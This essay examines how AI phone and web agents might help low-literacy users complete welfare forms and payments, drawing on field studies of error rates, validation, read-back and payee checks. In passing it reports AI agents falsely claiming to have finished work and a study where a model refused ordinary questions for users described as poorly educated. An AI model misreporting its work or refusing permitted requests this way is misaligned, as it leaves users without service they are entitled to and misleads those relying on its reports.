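The most obvious risk is losing control of the account. ClaveÚnica is meant to be personal and non-transferable, and a single key opens many government services. A mother who gets her son to complete a procedure has to type in the key while he watches or give it to him. Once he has the key, he can use it for every other service it opens. Customers of a kiosk or an internet café take a bigger risk, because they enter their details on a stranger's computer. An AI agent needs access too. OpenAI had Operator's users type in their own passwords, but that does not help someone who needed another person to type them.

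Users also lose the chance to follow what the helper does. Shankar, a 25-year-old in one of the Bangalore slums, said that when neighbours called him for help he "just" performed the tasks. He had fixed one family's television picture without telling them how, because he thought the details might confuse them. This was probably considerate, but it meant they would need him again the next time. Sushila could write phone numbers on her wall but not the names that went with them, and she could not read the contacts her daughter had stored in the phone.

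Help from someone in the same room sometimes teaches people to do the task themselves. Janaki got stuck on a menu when she tried to play a film, so she watched a friend's ten-year-old son press the up arrow, the circle and the triangle, and from then on she did it herself. A caller cannot learn this way from an agent that fills in a form on a distant computer. The agent could explain each step, as many as five times if needed, but the caller would have to know what to ask.

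Patience may be the agent's clearest advantage over human helpers. When Janaki's usual helpers were away, she felt uncomfortable asking other neighbours and put the task off until they returned. Each request uses up some of a helper's goodwill, so people limit how much they ask. Someone who has already bothered a neighbour twice may say "yes, that's right" to a third question just to let him go home. An AI agent is available at any hour and has no other commitments, so a caller can take her time and change her mind.

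Privacy is harder to compare because it depends on whom the user fears. Shankaramma, who was 65, let her grandson or daughter dial for her but would not ask her neighbour, who might listen in and spread rumours. Many of the sex workers Sambasivan met carried one phone for work and another for home because their families did not know what they did. For these women, an agent run by a distant company could be much safer than any helper nearby. The company would hold a record of what they said, which is a real drawback, but its staff would not gossip with their families or neighbours.

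Even this advantage depends on where the conversation takes place. The homes in the Bangalore slums were so cramped that people did much of their socialising on doorsteps and in the lanes. A woman who tells a phone agent her income and the date her husband died may be telling the neighbours too, whereas she could have whispered both to her daughter.

A helper may also have views about what the user should want. Many young women in Kenya buy contraceptives from pharmacies because these are quick, private and seem less judgemental than clinics. *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (Orii, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with young women and pharmacy staff, which identified moments when the pharmacist's beliefs or interests conflicted with the client's. The team designed a tablet app that the client would use alone in a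 side room, with headphones and spoken text in three languages, before talking to the pharmacist. This is a good answer to Parikh and Ghosh's worry about filtering, since she hears about seven methods before anyone can steer her towards one. The pharmacist can still answer her questions and notice if she has misunderstood. The workshops were for designing the app and cannot show whether it changes what young women choose.

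Family help is free apart from the favours owed, but people without a capable relative may have to pay, and those with only one option pay more. Raghunath and colleagues describe a widowed farmer in Kagera who could sell her surplus only if a certain transporter happened to drive through her village. He often underpaid her, and she could not bargain because she knew no other buyer. She had owned a phone for years, but the only numbers in it belonged to her children in the capital. Some mobile money vendors in Ghana overcharge customers in a similar position. An AI agent costs little to run for one more caller, so it could easily undercut a middleman, but it might not stay cheap once the middlemen had gone.

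### The same mistake for thousands of people

Human helpers make mistakes independently of one another. One may think money from a son abroad does not count as income, while another in the next village knows it does. An AI agent that gets this rule wrong will tend to misapply it to everyone who gives the same answer.

Haqdarshak, an Indian organisation that helps people claim welfare benefits, combines an AI search engine, which works by voice and text in Indian languages, with 52,000 local field workers who help people search and apply. According to *Voice-Powered AI Search Engine Helps Families Access Welfare Schemes Instantly*, published by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, it has helped 7.6 million families. That is about 146 families for each worker. A rule that one worker has learned wrongly would affect perhaps a few dozen of those families, while the same error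 in the shared system could reach every family the rule affects in 21 states.

Neighbours can also help each other notice a helper's mistake, but this is harder when the same mistake affects them all. When one woman's application fails and her friend's succeeds, they can compare what their helpers did. If both used the same agent and both failed, they may blame the rules rather than the agent.

Someone who sees many applications at once is more likely to spot an error they share. A benefits office that rejects 3,000 forms for the same reason can tell that something is wrong with the agent, and the agent's developer can correct the rule for everyone in a day, while retraining thousands of field workers would take far longer. But the office or developer has to look for the pattern, because no individual user can see it.

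### How far people trust AI

People may trust an AI agent readily even though it lacks the ties that support trust in a neighbour. *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (Kapania et al., 2022) surveyed 459 people in India and interviewed 32, before ChatGPT existed. About 79% of survey respondents were willing to accept decisions made by AI. The paper describes attitudes of faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude that made people tolerant of mistakes. Self-blame is the most worrying of these for oversight, because a user who thinks she spoke unclearly will not complain about the agent or warn others.

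That was before many people had used anything like today's agents. More recently, for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo and colleagues (2025) interviewed low-income Americans about using AI systems to deal with food assistance. When people believed that a system was competent, honest and on their side, they expected it to make applying easier. The researchers warn that some of this trust may be unjustified. They also found that AI could add burdens, including new things to learn and new worries. Trust may therefore get people to apply who would otherwise have given up, but also make them less likely to question what the system does.

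Neither group of researchers set out to study people who cannot read, so we can still largely only guess how much the widow would trust a phone agent. She might trust it more than a graduate would, because it speaks fluently and seems to come from an official source. She might also refuse to tell it anything until someone she knows has tried it, as the Tanzanian pilot suggests. Experiencing the agent's failures would probably affect her trust too, as it may have for the blind users in Kodandaram's study who chose not to use an agent for banking.

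These users need to adjust their trust to the task, as they already do with human helpers. Gauri trusted her grandson and her neighbour with different tasks, one with phones and the other with video players, because she had seen what each could do. An AI agent sounds equally confident on every task, which makes it hard to learn where it is weak.

### Compared with what?

Most people who would use an AI agent for a pension form do not have a patient, literate daughter who knows the benefit rules. They may have a middleman who charges for each page, a neighbour they are ashamed to ask, or nobody. An agent that falls short of such a daughter in many ways does not have to be very good to be better than these alternatives.

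Suppose that 100 women are entitled to a pension. Without the agent, half of them find a helper who gets nine applications in ten right, and the other half never apply. With the agent, 80 apply but only three-quarters of the applications are right. (These numbers are invented to show how the argument works.)

| | Right | Wrong | No application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpers only | 45 | 5 | 50 |
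| AI agent only | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The agent is less accurate than the helpers, but it gets 15 more women their pensions. It also produces 15 more wrong applications. On these figures, it does more good than harm as long as a wrong application harms a woman less than a right one helps her. That is probably true if the office returns the form and lets her try again, because she then loses only a bus fare and a few months. It may not be true if the office accuses her of fraud or bars her from reapplying. So the case for an imperfect agent depends heavily on how easily people can get mistakes corrected.

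The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Women who had nobody to ask gain from the agent, but those who had a good helper and switch to the agent because it is free see their chance of a correct application fall from 90% to 75%. If a ministry closed its help desk because the agent had raised the overall number of pensions, this second group would be worse off.

Haqdarshak's results partly support the more hopeful side of the argument. NITI Aayog reports that the families Haqdarshak helped have obtained more than $2.2 billion in benefits. Some of them would presumably have claimed anyway, and the figure does not include the cost of failed or mistaken applications. The result also came from AI combined with tens of thousands of field workers, so it provides little evidence of what the search engine would have achieved alone.

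Many people will have both a human helper and an AI agent, because their helper will use one. The 42% of Chileans who asked a son or daughter for help with government procedures can expect that child to hand some of the work to an agent before long. The agent's questions will then go to someone who can read them, which is an improvement. But a son may also approve his mother's income category without asking her about the money she earns from sewing.

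## How errors enter when someone else fills in the form

Anyone who fills in a form for another person has to turn what that person said into values the office will accept. A son who picks his mother's income category without asking what she earns from sewing makes an honest mistake. An AI agent does the same job in more steps, and each step can add an error.

### From a spoken answer to a stored record

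Suppose the widow's pension is open to people who live on less than 2,000 rupees a month, and the phone agent asks about her income. She answers in Hindi that her son sends *dedh hazaar*, or 1,500 rupees, in the months when he has work. The table follows her answer to the pension office. (The rule and the sums are invented.)

| Step | What the agent does | An error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Listens until she stops speaking | She pauses after "my son sends", and the agent takes this as her whole answer |
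| Transcription | Turns the sound into text | *Dedh hazaar* becomes *dhai hazaar*, which is 2,500 |
| Extraction | Picks out the value the form needs | It enters the sum for every month, though her son sends it only in some |
| Validation | Checks the value against fixed rules | It accepts 2,500, which is a possible income |
| Branching | Uses the value to choose the next question | It skips the questions meant for people below the limit |
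| Submission | Sends the form to the office | The value lands in the wrong box, or the form never leaves |

FormBharo, the phone agent that Dalmia and colleagues built for a maternal health programme, uses one program to detect when the caller has stopped speaking and another to transcribe her words. A language model extracts every value it can find in the transcript. Rule-based software then validates the values, stores them and picks the next question, which a second language model phrases and a synthetic voice speaks. The researchers kept language models out of validating answers and picking questions so that those steps follow the same rules on every call.

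Some errors can come from settings the caller doesn't know about. FormBharo treats about 0.6 seconds of silence as the end of an answer, which is short for someone trying to remember a date. The agent stops and listens if the caller starts speaking again while it is working, so a pause won't necessarily cause an error. The agent also ignores sounds below a certain loudness, which could include a soft voice.

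While the extraction model works, the agent says something brief, such as "all right", so that the caller does not wait in silence. She may take this to mean that the agent has recorded her answer correctly, but the agent says it without waiting for her answer to be checked against the rules.

Submission is the hardest step for the user to follow, because the conversation is already over and an agent may say it has finished work when it hasn't, as the complaints about false reports showed.

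### The same data entered in three ways

Human helpers also make errors when they enter data. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Data Collection on Mobile Phones* (Patnaik, Brunskill and Thies, 2009) measured these errors among 13 health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat, India, all literate and with at least ten years of schooling. In each pair of participants, one played a tuberculosis patient and read answers from a sheet, while the other reported 11 items, such as the patient's temperature, weight and cough.

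Each participant tried three methods: an electronic form on a basic phone, a coded text message they put together from a printed card, and a call to a live operator, who typed in what the participant said.

| | Electronic form | Text message | Live operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 12 of 286 (4.2%) | 13 of 286 (4.5%) | 1 of 220 (0.45%) |
| Reports with at least one error | 10 of 26 | 10 of 26 | 1 of 20 |
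| Average time per report | 99 seconds | 97 seconds | 140 seconds |

A report is right only if every entry is right, so even a 4% error rate per entry can leave many reports with an error. If errors are independent and each entry has a probability *p* of being wrong, a report with 11 entries contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^11. That probability is 38% for the electronic form, 40% for the text message and 5% for the operator, close to what the researchers observed. At the electronic form's error rate, 72% of forms with 30 entries would contain an error.

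The operator probably did so well because they had to repeat each answer to the caller before recording it. The only error came when the operator typed a weight of 69 kg as 59. The callers made none, even though the line was often so bad that calls dropped and had to start again. Although using an operator was the most accurate method, it was also the least popular, and only one of the 13 participants liked it best.

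Patnaik and her co-authors moved their own tuberculosis programme from electronic forms to a live operator because of these results, but the study is too small to settle much. One error in 220 entries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, at which roughly a quarter of reports would contain an error. The operator was Patnaik herself, who had more reason to be careful than a clerk taking a hundred calls a day. Six community health workers made 10 of the 12 errors on the electronic form. They had less schooling and less experience with phones than the hospital staff, but they had also trained in a larger group, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

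Other field studies have found both higher and lower error rates. Patnaik and her co-authors cite a malaria study in the Gambia in which workers with five days' training got 0.1% to 0.6% of entries wrong on handheld computers. They also cite a survey in Peru in which people answered questions about themselves after two or three minutes of training, and 14% of their electronic answers differed from their answers on paper. The Peruvian survey is closer to the situation of someone who fills in a benefit form once in her life.

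In Ethiopia, 25 health workers kept maternal health records both on paper and on smartphones. According to *Quality of routine health data collected by health workers using smartphone* (2017), 2.8% of the smartphone entries were wrong, compared with 1.1% on paper, and more than half of the smartphone errors were in text fields. But 99.2% of the smartphone entries were complete, compared with 91.3% on paper. Wrong entries are harder for a clerk to notice and ask about than gaps, because they look like correct ones.

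### Why wrong values pass validation

A validation rule checks only whether the form allows a value, so it misses any error that produces an allowed value. In Gujarat, for example, one participant entered a weight of 68 kg as 67, and another reported a heavy cough as mild. Patnaik and colleagues judged that only three of the 12 errors on the electronic form were evident from the submitted values, and that five of the 12 could have been dangerous for a real patient.

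How many errors a validation rule can catch depends on the field. A wrong answer to a yes/no question always passes, because both answers are permitted. FormBharo requires a phone number to have ten digits, which catches a missing digit but not a changed one. It can also require a date to be in the past, which would catch a wrong birth year only if that year was in the future.

Tighter rules catch more errors. One participant in Gujarat texted a weight of 826 kg, which a simple upper limit would have stopped. Another entered 68 kg as 93, a possible weight that software could have queried by comparing it with the patient's last visit. Neither check would catch 68 entered as 67. Tighter rules also reject more answers that are unusual but true, and in FormBharo this can end the call. After a few failed attempts at a question, the agent skips some fields, but for five of the 12 it hangs up and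 marks the form incomplete. A mother who cannot give her child's date of birth in a way the rules accept may therefore never get into the programme.

Developers can do better by building redundancy into the value itself. *User Errors in SMS Based Reporting Systems* (Pervaiz, Perrier and colleagues, 2015) describes a disease reporting system in Punjab, Pakistan. Health workers read three-digit codes off a cardboard wheel and sent them by text message. The third digit is a check digit calculated from the other two, so at most one in ten three-digit numbers is a valid code. Changing any single digit of a valid code always makes it invalid. The check flagged 2,867 of 125,769 reports, or 2.3%. Without it, many of these would presumably have been recorded as a different disease or number of cases.

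Check digits work well against typing errors, but a health worker who turns the wheel to the wrong disease still gets a valid code. Similarly, a check digit could catch the error if the agent misheard the widow's account number, but not if it chose the wrong income category for her.

Wrong values can also change which questions the caller hears. If FormBharo records a pregnant woman as not pregnant, it asks for the name of her newborn child, and she will probably object. But if it wrongly records that her phone number is linked to her clinic, it does not ask which number is linked. She is unlikely to notice, because she did not know the form included that question.

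### How well a phone agent fills in a form

Dalmia and colleagues published their tests of FormBharo in August 2026. The enrolment form has 12 fields, and a caller has to answer 8 to 11 of them, depending on her earlier answers. The fields include her name, district, clinic, stage of pregnancy, phone numbers and the last four digits of her national identity number.

The researchers created five fictional mothers and wrote 240 call scripts that covered every path through the form. Five women, all native Hindi speakers, recorded the answers under four conditions: a good recording, background noise, a change in distance from the microphone and a change in speaking pace. This gave 960 simulated calls. The researchers then measured the share of fields that were filled in correctly.

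Given a perfect transcript, nine of the 11 language models tested got at least 98% of the fields right. With transcripts that software made from the recordings, the typical model's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the transcriber. In the worst combination of transcriber and model, it fell from nearly 100% to 59%. For the pilot, the researchers chose Scribe v2 to transcribe and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to extract the values. Gemini got 100% of the fields right from perfect transcripts and 92.5% from Scribe's, so the errors began with the transcription.

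More expensive models would hardly have helped. The most accurate combination with Scribe v2 scored 93.5% but was too slow for a phone conversation.

If 92.5% of fields are right and errors are independent, a caller who answers eight questions has about a 54% chance (0.925^8) of ending up with an entirely correct form. A caller who answers 11 has about a 42% chance. Errors in real calls are probably not independent. If they cluster in a few calls, more forms will be entirely correct. If they are spread out, with no more than one in each form, only 40% of forms with eight answers and 18% of those with 11 will be entirely correct.

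These benchmark results do not show what happened to real mothers. The researchers chose names and districts that are hard to transcribe, so ordinary callers might do better. But the recorded answers were complete and well formed, whereas real callers hesitate, correct themselves and give partial answers. A real caller may also be both far from the microphone and in a noisy room, while the benchmark tests only one such difficulty at a time.

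The researchers also accepted different spellings of the same spoken name, such as "Laxmi" for "Lakshmi", when they graded extraction. This is reasonable for a health programme that wants to know whom it is calling, but a pension office that compares the name with an identity card may reject a different spelling.

The caller has little chance to catch these errors. Dalmia and colleagues graded the agent's replies partly on whether the agent avoided repeating the value it had just captured, probably to keep the calls short. They write that using the agent at scale will require ways to confirm or correct what it captured.

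### Who picks the official category

FormBharo's form asks for information a mother can be expected to know. Many welfare forms also ask applicants to sort themselves into official categories. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces* (R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard this can be. The researchers asked 15 low-income workers at a university campus to find a suitable welfare scheme using two apps. myScheme, a government app, makes users fill in a form about themselves. Prabodhini, which the researchers built, lets users describe their situation aloud in their own language.

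All 15 participants found a list of schemes with Prabodhini, taking 49 seconds on average. Nine found one with myScheme, taking 118 seconds on average, and only two of those nine did it without help. The other six could not use myScheme because it was not available in Telugu.

Even those who could read the form did not always understand it. One question was whether they were below the official poverty line, and most either did not know or found the question confusing. Another was whether they worked in the "organised" or "unorganised" sector, terms that meant little to cleaners and security guards. Some were unsure about "urban" and "rural", and suggested "city" and "village" instead.

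This is good evidence that poor people with little schooling can use a voice system when they cannot complete a form. The results don't show whether the system is accurate, because the researchers stopped timing when a list of schemes appeared and did not report whether the schemes were the right ones. They were also testing their own app, although they did not tell the participants this.

The office still needs to know whether an applicant is below the poverty line, so an agent that spares her the question has to answer it for her. She will probably find the call easier than the form. But if the agent puts her in the wrong category without telling her, she has no warning that anything is wrong, whereas a confused user of myScheme knew she was stuck and could ask for help.

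### Which callers the models serve worst

FormBharo scored 92.5% in Hindi and is likely to do worse in other languages. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 transcription systems on unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages. Scribe v2, the transcriber that FormBharo uses, had a word error rate (words wrong, left out or added per 100 words spoken) of 7.7% in Hindi, 20.3% in Chhattisgarhi and 23.5% in Bhojpuri.

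Averaged over four systems, the error rate also varied by district, from about 4% in one to 44% in another. For speakers of Chhattisgarhi who had moved south to Tamil Nadu, it was between 55% and 65%. Differences by income and gender were small, and the systems did slightly worse on people with higher incomes, possibly because those speakers mix more English into their speech. Speaking a less common language therefore seems to make a caller harder to transcribe, but poverty in itself does not.

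Short answers are also harder to transcribe than long ones. Amazon's system had an error rate of 18.7% on stretches of speech under two seconds, which give it little context, and 10.5% on those longer than five seconds. A caller who just says "yes" or names her district may well speak for less than two seconds.

Some of these errors are harmless. In *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), three people independently transcribed the same Hindi recordings from 102 districts, and any two of them differed on 10% to 13% of words, often because Hindi allows several spellings. When the researchers accepted any version that a human transcriber had used, the best system's error rate fell from 19.0% to 12.3%. All ten systems did worse on English words in Hindi sentences, by 3 to 16 percentage points. This could be a problem for welfare calls, since official terms in India are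 often English.

A language model may also respond differently to the same question depending on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by putting a short biography of an invented user before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little schooling or weak English. Claude Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% with no biography. In one refusal, it said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

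These models are more than two years old. The biographies were often close to caricature, and real users rarely introduce themselves this way. The results also varied. GPT-4 showed no significant difference when Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared biographies that differed only in schooling and country.

Newer evidence supports this, but the effects are modest. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models the same writing requests in more and less fluent English. Spelling mistakes in a request did not carry over into the response, but poor organisation and a limited vocabulary did. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Users who write in their own language may also get worse responses. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), answers in Hindi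 and Swahili were consistently worse than answers in English. The Hindi answers still scored lower after translation into English, so grader bias against Hindi does not fully explain their lower scores.

None of these three studies tested form-filling. They matter most for an agent that explains rules or decides which category applies, because its user may get a worse answer and is less able to notice the error. FormBharo is less exposed to this problem because it selects questions by fixed rules, so a caller who sounds uneducated gets the same questions as everyone else.

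### What a wrong entry costs

A figure such as 92.5% counts every field equally, but some errors matter much more than others. If FormBharo misspells the name of a clinic, someone can probably still identify it. If it gets the WhatsApp number wrong, a stranger may receive the messages meant for the mother, who may think the programme never started. Dalmia and colleagues warn that wrong data could delay or deny access to care, though they report no such case from the pilot.

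If the agent records the widow's income as 2,500 rupees instead of 1,500, she gets no pension. If it records too low an income for an applicant above the limit, that applicant may receive and spend a pension for two years before the office asks for it back.

A single wrong entry can end a pension that someone already receives. In 2022 the Indian state of Haryana stopped paying 102-year-old Duli Chand his pension because its records listed him as dead. Indian newspapers reported that he held a mock wedding procession through Rohtak to show that he was alive. No validation rule would have flagged the entry, since most men born that long ago have died.

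## Asking the user before acting

An agent can catch some wrong entries by asking the user about them before it submits the form. Most agents already do this in some way. But every question takes the user's time and attention, and asking helps only if the user can tell a wrong entry from a right one. The widow can do this for some parts of her pension form but not for others.

### When a question is worth asking

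A simple model helps to choose the questions. Suppose that an entry is wrong with probability *e*, that the user objects to a wrong entry with probability *d* (the detection rate), and that a wrong entry she lets through costs her *L*. Asking about the entry then saves her *e·d·L* on average. The question itself costs *c* in time and trouble. She may also object to a correct entry, with probability *f*, and redoing correct work costs *r*. Asking is worthwhile when

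*e·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *e*)·*f·r*

Take two entries on the pension form, each with a 4% chance of being wrong. A mistake in either costs the widow 1,000 rupees, a question costs her 5 rupees' worth of time, and she never objects to a correct entry. If the agent reads out a wrong birth date, she notices four times in five. If it reads out a wrong income code, she notices one time in twenty, because the code means nothing to her. (All these numbers are invented.)

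| Entry read aloud | Detection rate | Average saving | Cost of asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 80% | 32 rupees | 5 rupees | 27 rupees |
| Income code | 5% | 2 rupees | 5 rupees | −3 rupees |

With these costs, asking a question saves more money than it costs once the detection rate passes 12.5%. If she also wrongly objects to one correct entry in ten, and each such objection costs 50 rupees to sort out, the threshold rises to 24.5%.

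Higher stakes can make even the income code worth asking about. If a wrong code costs her 20,000 rupees, the question gains her 35 rupees on average. But she still misses 19 out of 20 wrong codes, and her expected loss falls only from 800 rupees to 760. Because the model only compares asking with not asking, it can count a question as worth asking even when the question barely reduces her expected loss.

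It may help more to ask her about the facts behind the code. Suppose half of the wrong codes come from a wrong fact, such as how much her son sends, and the other half from misapplying the office's rule. If two questions about the money catch 80% of the factual errors, they catch 40% of all wrong codes. At the original stake of 1,000 rupees, they would save her 16 rupees and cost her 10. No question to her will catch the other half, because she doesn't know the rule.

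The model leaves out at least one cost. When she says yes, the agent records that she confirmed the entry. If the office later rejects the code, the company behind the agent can point to her answer, even though she had no way to judge the code. A pointless question may therefore cost her more than 3 rupees.

### Reading values back

In a read-back, the agent repeats a value aloud so that the person who gave it can correct it. The live operator in Gujarat, who made one error in 220 entries, did this with every answer. The sample call in Patnaik and colleagues' paper shows two versions. When the health worker gives the patient's name, the operator asks "That's Pavathi, right?" and waits for a yes before recording it. When the worker gives a temperature, the operator repeats the number and records it without waiting for a reply. The second version is quicker, but it relies on the worker to interrupt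 if the number is wrong, and someone who thinks she is talking to an official may be reluctant to do that.

Read-back adds little time. The calls took 41 seconds longer than the electronic form, or less than four seconds for each of the 11 items, and the bad phone lines must account for some of that. It is harder to say how much read-back improved accuracy, because no operator in the study recorded answers without repeating them. A live operator can also hear hesitation and ask again about a strange value. The operator's one error, a typing slip, shows a limit of the method, because nobody read the typed value back.

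Reading answers back to the caller is one way to add the confirmation that Dalmia and colleagues expect FormBharo to need at scale, although their grading penalized replies that repeated the caller's answer. If read-back caught 80% of the wrong fields in their tests, the share of wrong fields would fall from 7.5% to 1.5%, and the chance of getting every answer right on an eight-answer form would rise from about 54% to 89%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent records every correction properly. The second assumption is optimistic, since a mother who corrects her district has to say the same difficult name to the same transcription software. The agent could make a second failure less likely by offering her a few similar district names to choose from, or by taking a phone number one digit at a time.

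The agent also has to read back the value it has stored. If it replays her own words, she will recognise them and say yes, even if it stored the wrong value. If it heard *dedh hazaar* (1,500) as *dhai hazaar* (2,500), it could ask about "two thousand five hundred rupees" in plain Hindi numerals, which she is less likely to confuse with what she said. She still can't check spelling this way.

### Showing who will get the money

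Reading an account number back to the user does little if she does not know it by heart. A payee check replaces the number with the account owner's name, which she may well know.

The best-known example is M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile money service in Kenya. Senders used to see only the recipient's number before paying and got the name in a message afterward, according to CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*. By October 2015, about 12,000 customers a day were calling to reverse payments to the wrong person. Safaricom (2015) gave this figure when it launched a check called Hakikisha, Swahili for "confirm", for its 21.7 million M-Pesa customers.

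The early versions displayed the name and gave the sender 15 seconds to dial a number that cancelled the payment. If the sender did nothing, the payment went through. Many customers did not know what to do, a product manager told the news site TechCabal, so Safaricom replaced the countdown with a prompt that holds the payment until the sender answers yes or no. By early 2025, reversal requests had fallen from 12,000 a day to 4,000, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom's big fix*.

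The fall probably reflects both the name check and its redesign. TechCabal credits only the redesign, but the starting figure matches the one from 2015, before any name check existed. The numbers come from the company, have no comparison group, and count only mistakes that customers noticed and reported. But M-Pesa had grown to 34 million subscribers by then, so requests per customer fell by nearly 80%. Few other confirmation designs have evidence from millions of people sending their own money.

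Replacing a countdown with a prompt also matters for phone agents. If a call drops while the agent is waiting for an answer, the agent should leave the form unsent.

Hakikisha works on every handset and also covers withdrawals and payments to shops, according to Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal*. But it shows the name as text, so a user who cannot read needs to hear it. She would then have a good chance of noticing that an account belongs to a stranger. She should hear her own name for the account on the pension form.

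In December 2025 Safaricom began asking some customers to type the recipient's number a second time, as Techish's *Safaricom now requires users to reconfirm M-PESA recipient number* (2025) reports. This annoyed some of them. Typing the number again takes more thought than pressing "yes", and it suits people who can read digits but not words. It doesn't help if the sender copied the number down wrongly, because she will type the same wrong number twice. An agent that types the number for her could also enter the same wrong number twice.

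In the United Kingdom, the payer enters a name along with the account number, and the bank checks whether the two match. This check, called Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of payments on the country's main instant payment system and runs over two million times a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The European Union's version started in October 2025. For a user who cannot read, this arrangement has an advantage over M-Pesa's because the bank's computer compares the names, so the agent needs to interrupt her only when they differ.

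The British evidence shows how widely banks use the name check, but not how many mistakes it prevents. The regulator calls the check a success without giving a figure for its effect. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assesses the rules on reimbursing victims and the publication of banks' fraud data, but not the name check.

Payee checks reduce privacy, because anyone who knows a phone number can start a payment to find out whose it is. M-Pesa now limits customers to five such look-ups a day. Payee checks also don't protect a user who has chosen the wrong person to pay. If a swindler has given her his real name, she will hear the name she expects and approve the payment.

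### Voice, pictures and a live operator

An interface's confirmations can protect only people who can use it. *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 58 people from slums in Bangalore who could read isolated words at most. The researchers told each participant that a sibling in another town urgently needed 400 rupees, and asked them to send it by phone using one of three versions of the same service.

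| | Text menus | Spoken menus | Pictures with spoken instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the money | 0 of 20 | 13 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time, if they finished | – | 5.2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average prompts from the researcher, if they finished | – | 4 | 14 |

Nobody managed to use the text menus, even with a researcher encouraging them. With the spoken menus, a researcher listened in and chose which recording to play next, so speech recognition did not cause the five failures. Some participants did not understand what mobile banking was. Others were confused by banking terms, even in their own language. A few thought the recording was a person and kept answering "Yes Sir" or "What Sir?" All seven people who had used a voice menu before succeeded, compared with six of the other 11.

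An AI agent would handle "What Sir?" far better than a recording, since it can explain itself in simpler words. "Yes Sir" is more of a problem, because the recordings could not act on it, but an agent that has just asked "Shall I send 400 rupees to this number?" may take it as permission.

Everyone who used the pictures finished, but slowly. Participants were afraid that pressing a key might break the phone, and they needed a lot of encouragement from the person beside them. The comparison with voice is also not quite fair, because the picture group had watched a video acting out how the service works, while the voice group had only heard an explanation. Medhi and colleagues think the video helped people understand.

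The study's main limitation for oversight is that it measured whether people finished, which they could do by pressing OK on every screen or saying yes to everything. The researchers did not insert a wrong amount or recipient to see who would notice. The results therefore rule out text for these users, but they do not show that users detect errors at a high rate with voice or pictures.

Medhi and colleagues suggest combining spoken input with pictures on the screen. An agent could ask for confirmation in the same way, saying "four hundred rupees" while the phone shows four 100-rupee notes, so that the user can check the amount by ear and by eye. Most of the 90 people they interviewed in four countries could not follow the text of a payment receipt, but almost all could pick out the numbers and knew what they meant. A basic phone could therefore show the amount in large digits during the call.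 This would help only when the user already knows the number, as with a payment she asked for.

A live operator avoids most of these difficulties, because the caller can ask what a word means and the operator can hear when the caller is confused. Patnaik and colleagues expected an operator to cost their tuberculosis programme $4.59 per patient over the whole treatment, and electronic forms $7.89, mainly because the forms needed more expensive phones. Capable phones have become much cheaper since 2008, so forms probably now cost less than an operator, and an AI agent costs less than either. But the operator is still a useful standard for judging an agent's confirmations, and a possible fallback for callers who cannot follow them.

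### Asking for the decision in the user's own words

Someone who says yes out of politeness sounds the same as someone who understands what they are agreeing to. When doctors ask for consent to an operation, they can tell the difference by asking the patient to explain in her own words what will happen and what could go wrong, a method known as teach-back. A patient who agreed without understanding cannot do this, so the doctor learns that the explanation failed and tries another one.

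Before a decision that is hard to undo, an agent could ask the user to describe what she expects to happen. Suppose a widow's pension can be paid into her own account or a relative's, and the agent has entered her own. It asks her how the money will reach her, and she says that her son will collect it and bring it home. She may have misunderstood the form, or the agent may have misunderstood her. Either way, the agent now has a reason to stop that it would not have had if it had only asked "Is that all right?"

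Teach-back takes longer than a yes-or-no question. If her time and trouble are valued at 20 rupees, then given the other numbers in the model, it must catch more than half of all errors to be worthwhile. It suits one or two large decisions in a call, but would be absurd for a clinic's name. It can also feel like an exam, particularly to someone who is ashamed of having left school early. Doctors soften this by saying they want to check how well they explained things, and an agent can say the same.

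We can only guess how well teach-back would work with an agent. A doctor has years of practice judging patients' answers, while the agent would judge the user's answer with the same transcription and language model that may have caused the misunderstanding. It might accept a vague answer as close enough. Teach-back also tests only whether she understands the decision, so she could explain perfectly that she is in the lower income category when she belongs in a different one.

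### Pausing at real choices

Users often don't know there was a choice to make. In the field study for *Morae*, a web agent used by four blind participants reported completing 484 tasks in a week. Of these, 189 were correct and 113 were plain failures. In 107, the user had left something out, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one. Interviews suggested that in 95% of the cases where the agent went ahead without asking, participants never realised they had a choice.

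The researchers then built Morae, an agent that looks for such choices. At each step it checks whether several options fit the user's request or whether the request is incomplete. If so, it collects the details the user would need to choose, then pauses. For example, when a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and three flavours cost the same, Morae describes the differences and lets her pick one with her screen reader.

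Ten blind and low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and with TaxyAI, the simpler agent from which the researchers had developed Morae.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Seconds per task | 129 | 87 | 56 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it was the slowest. One said they would personally be comfortable with fewer pauses, but thought other blind users might want more.

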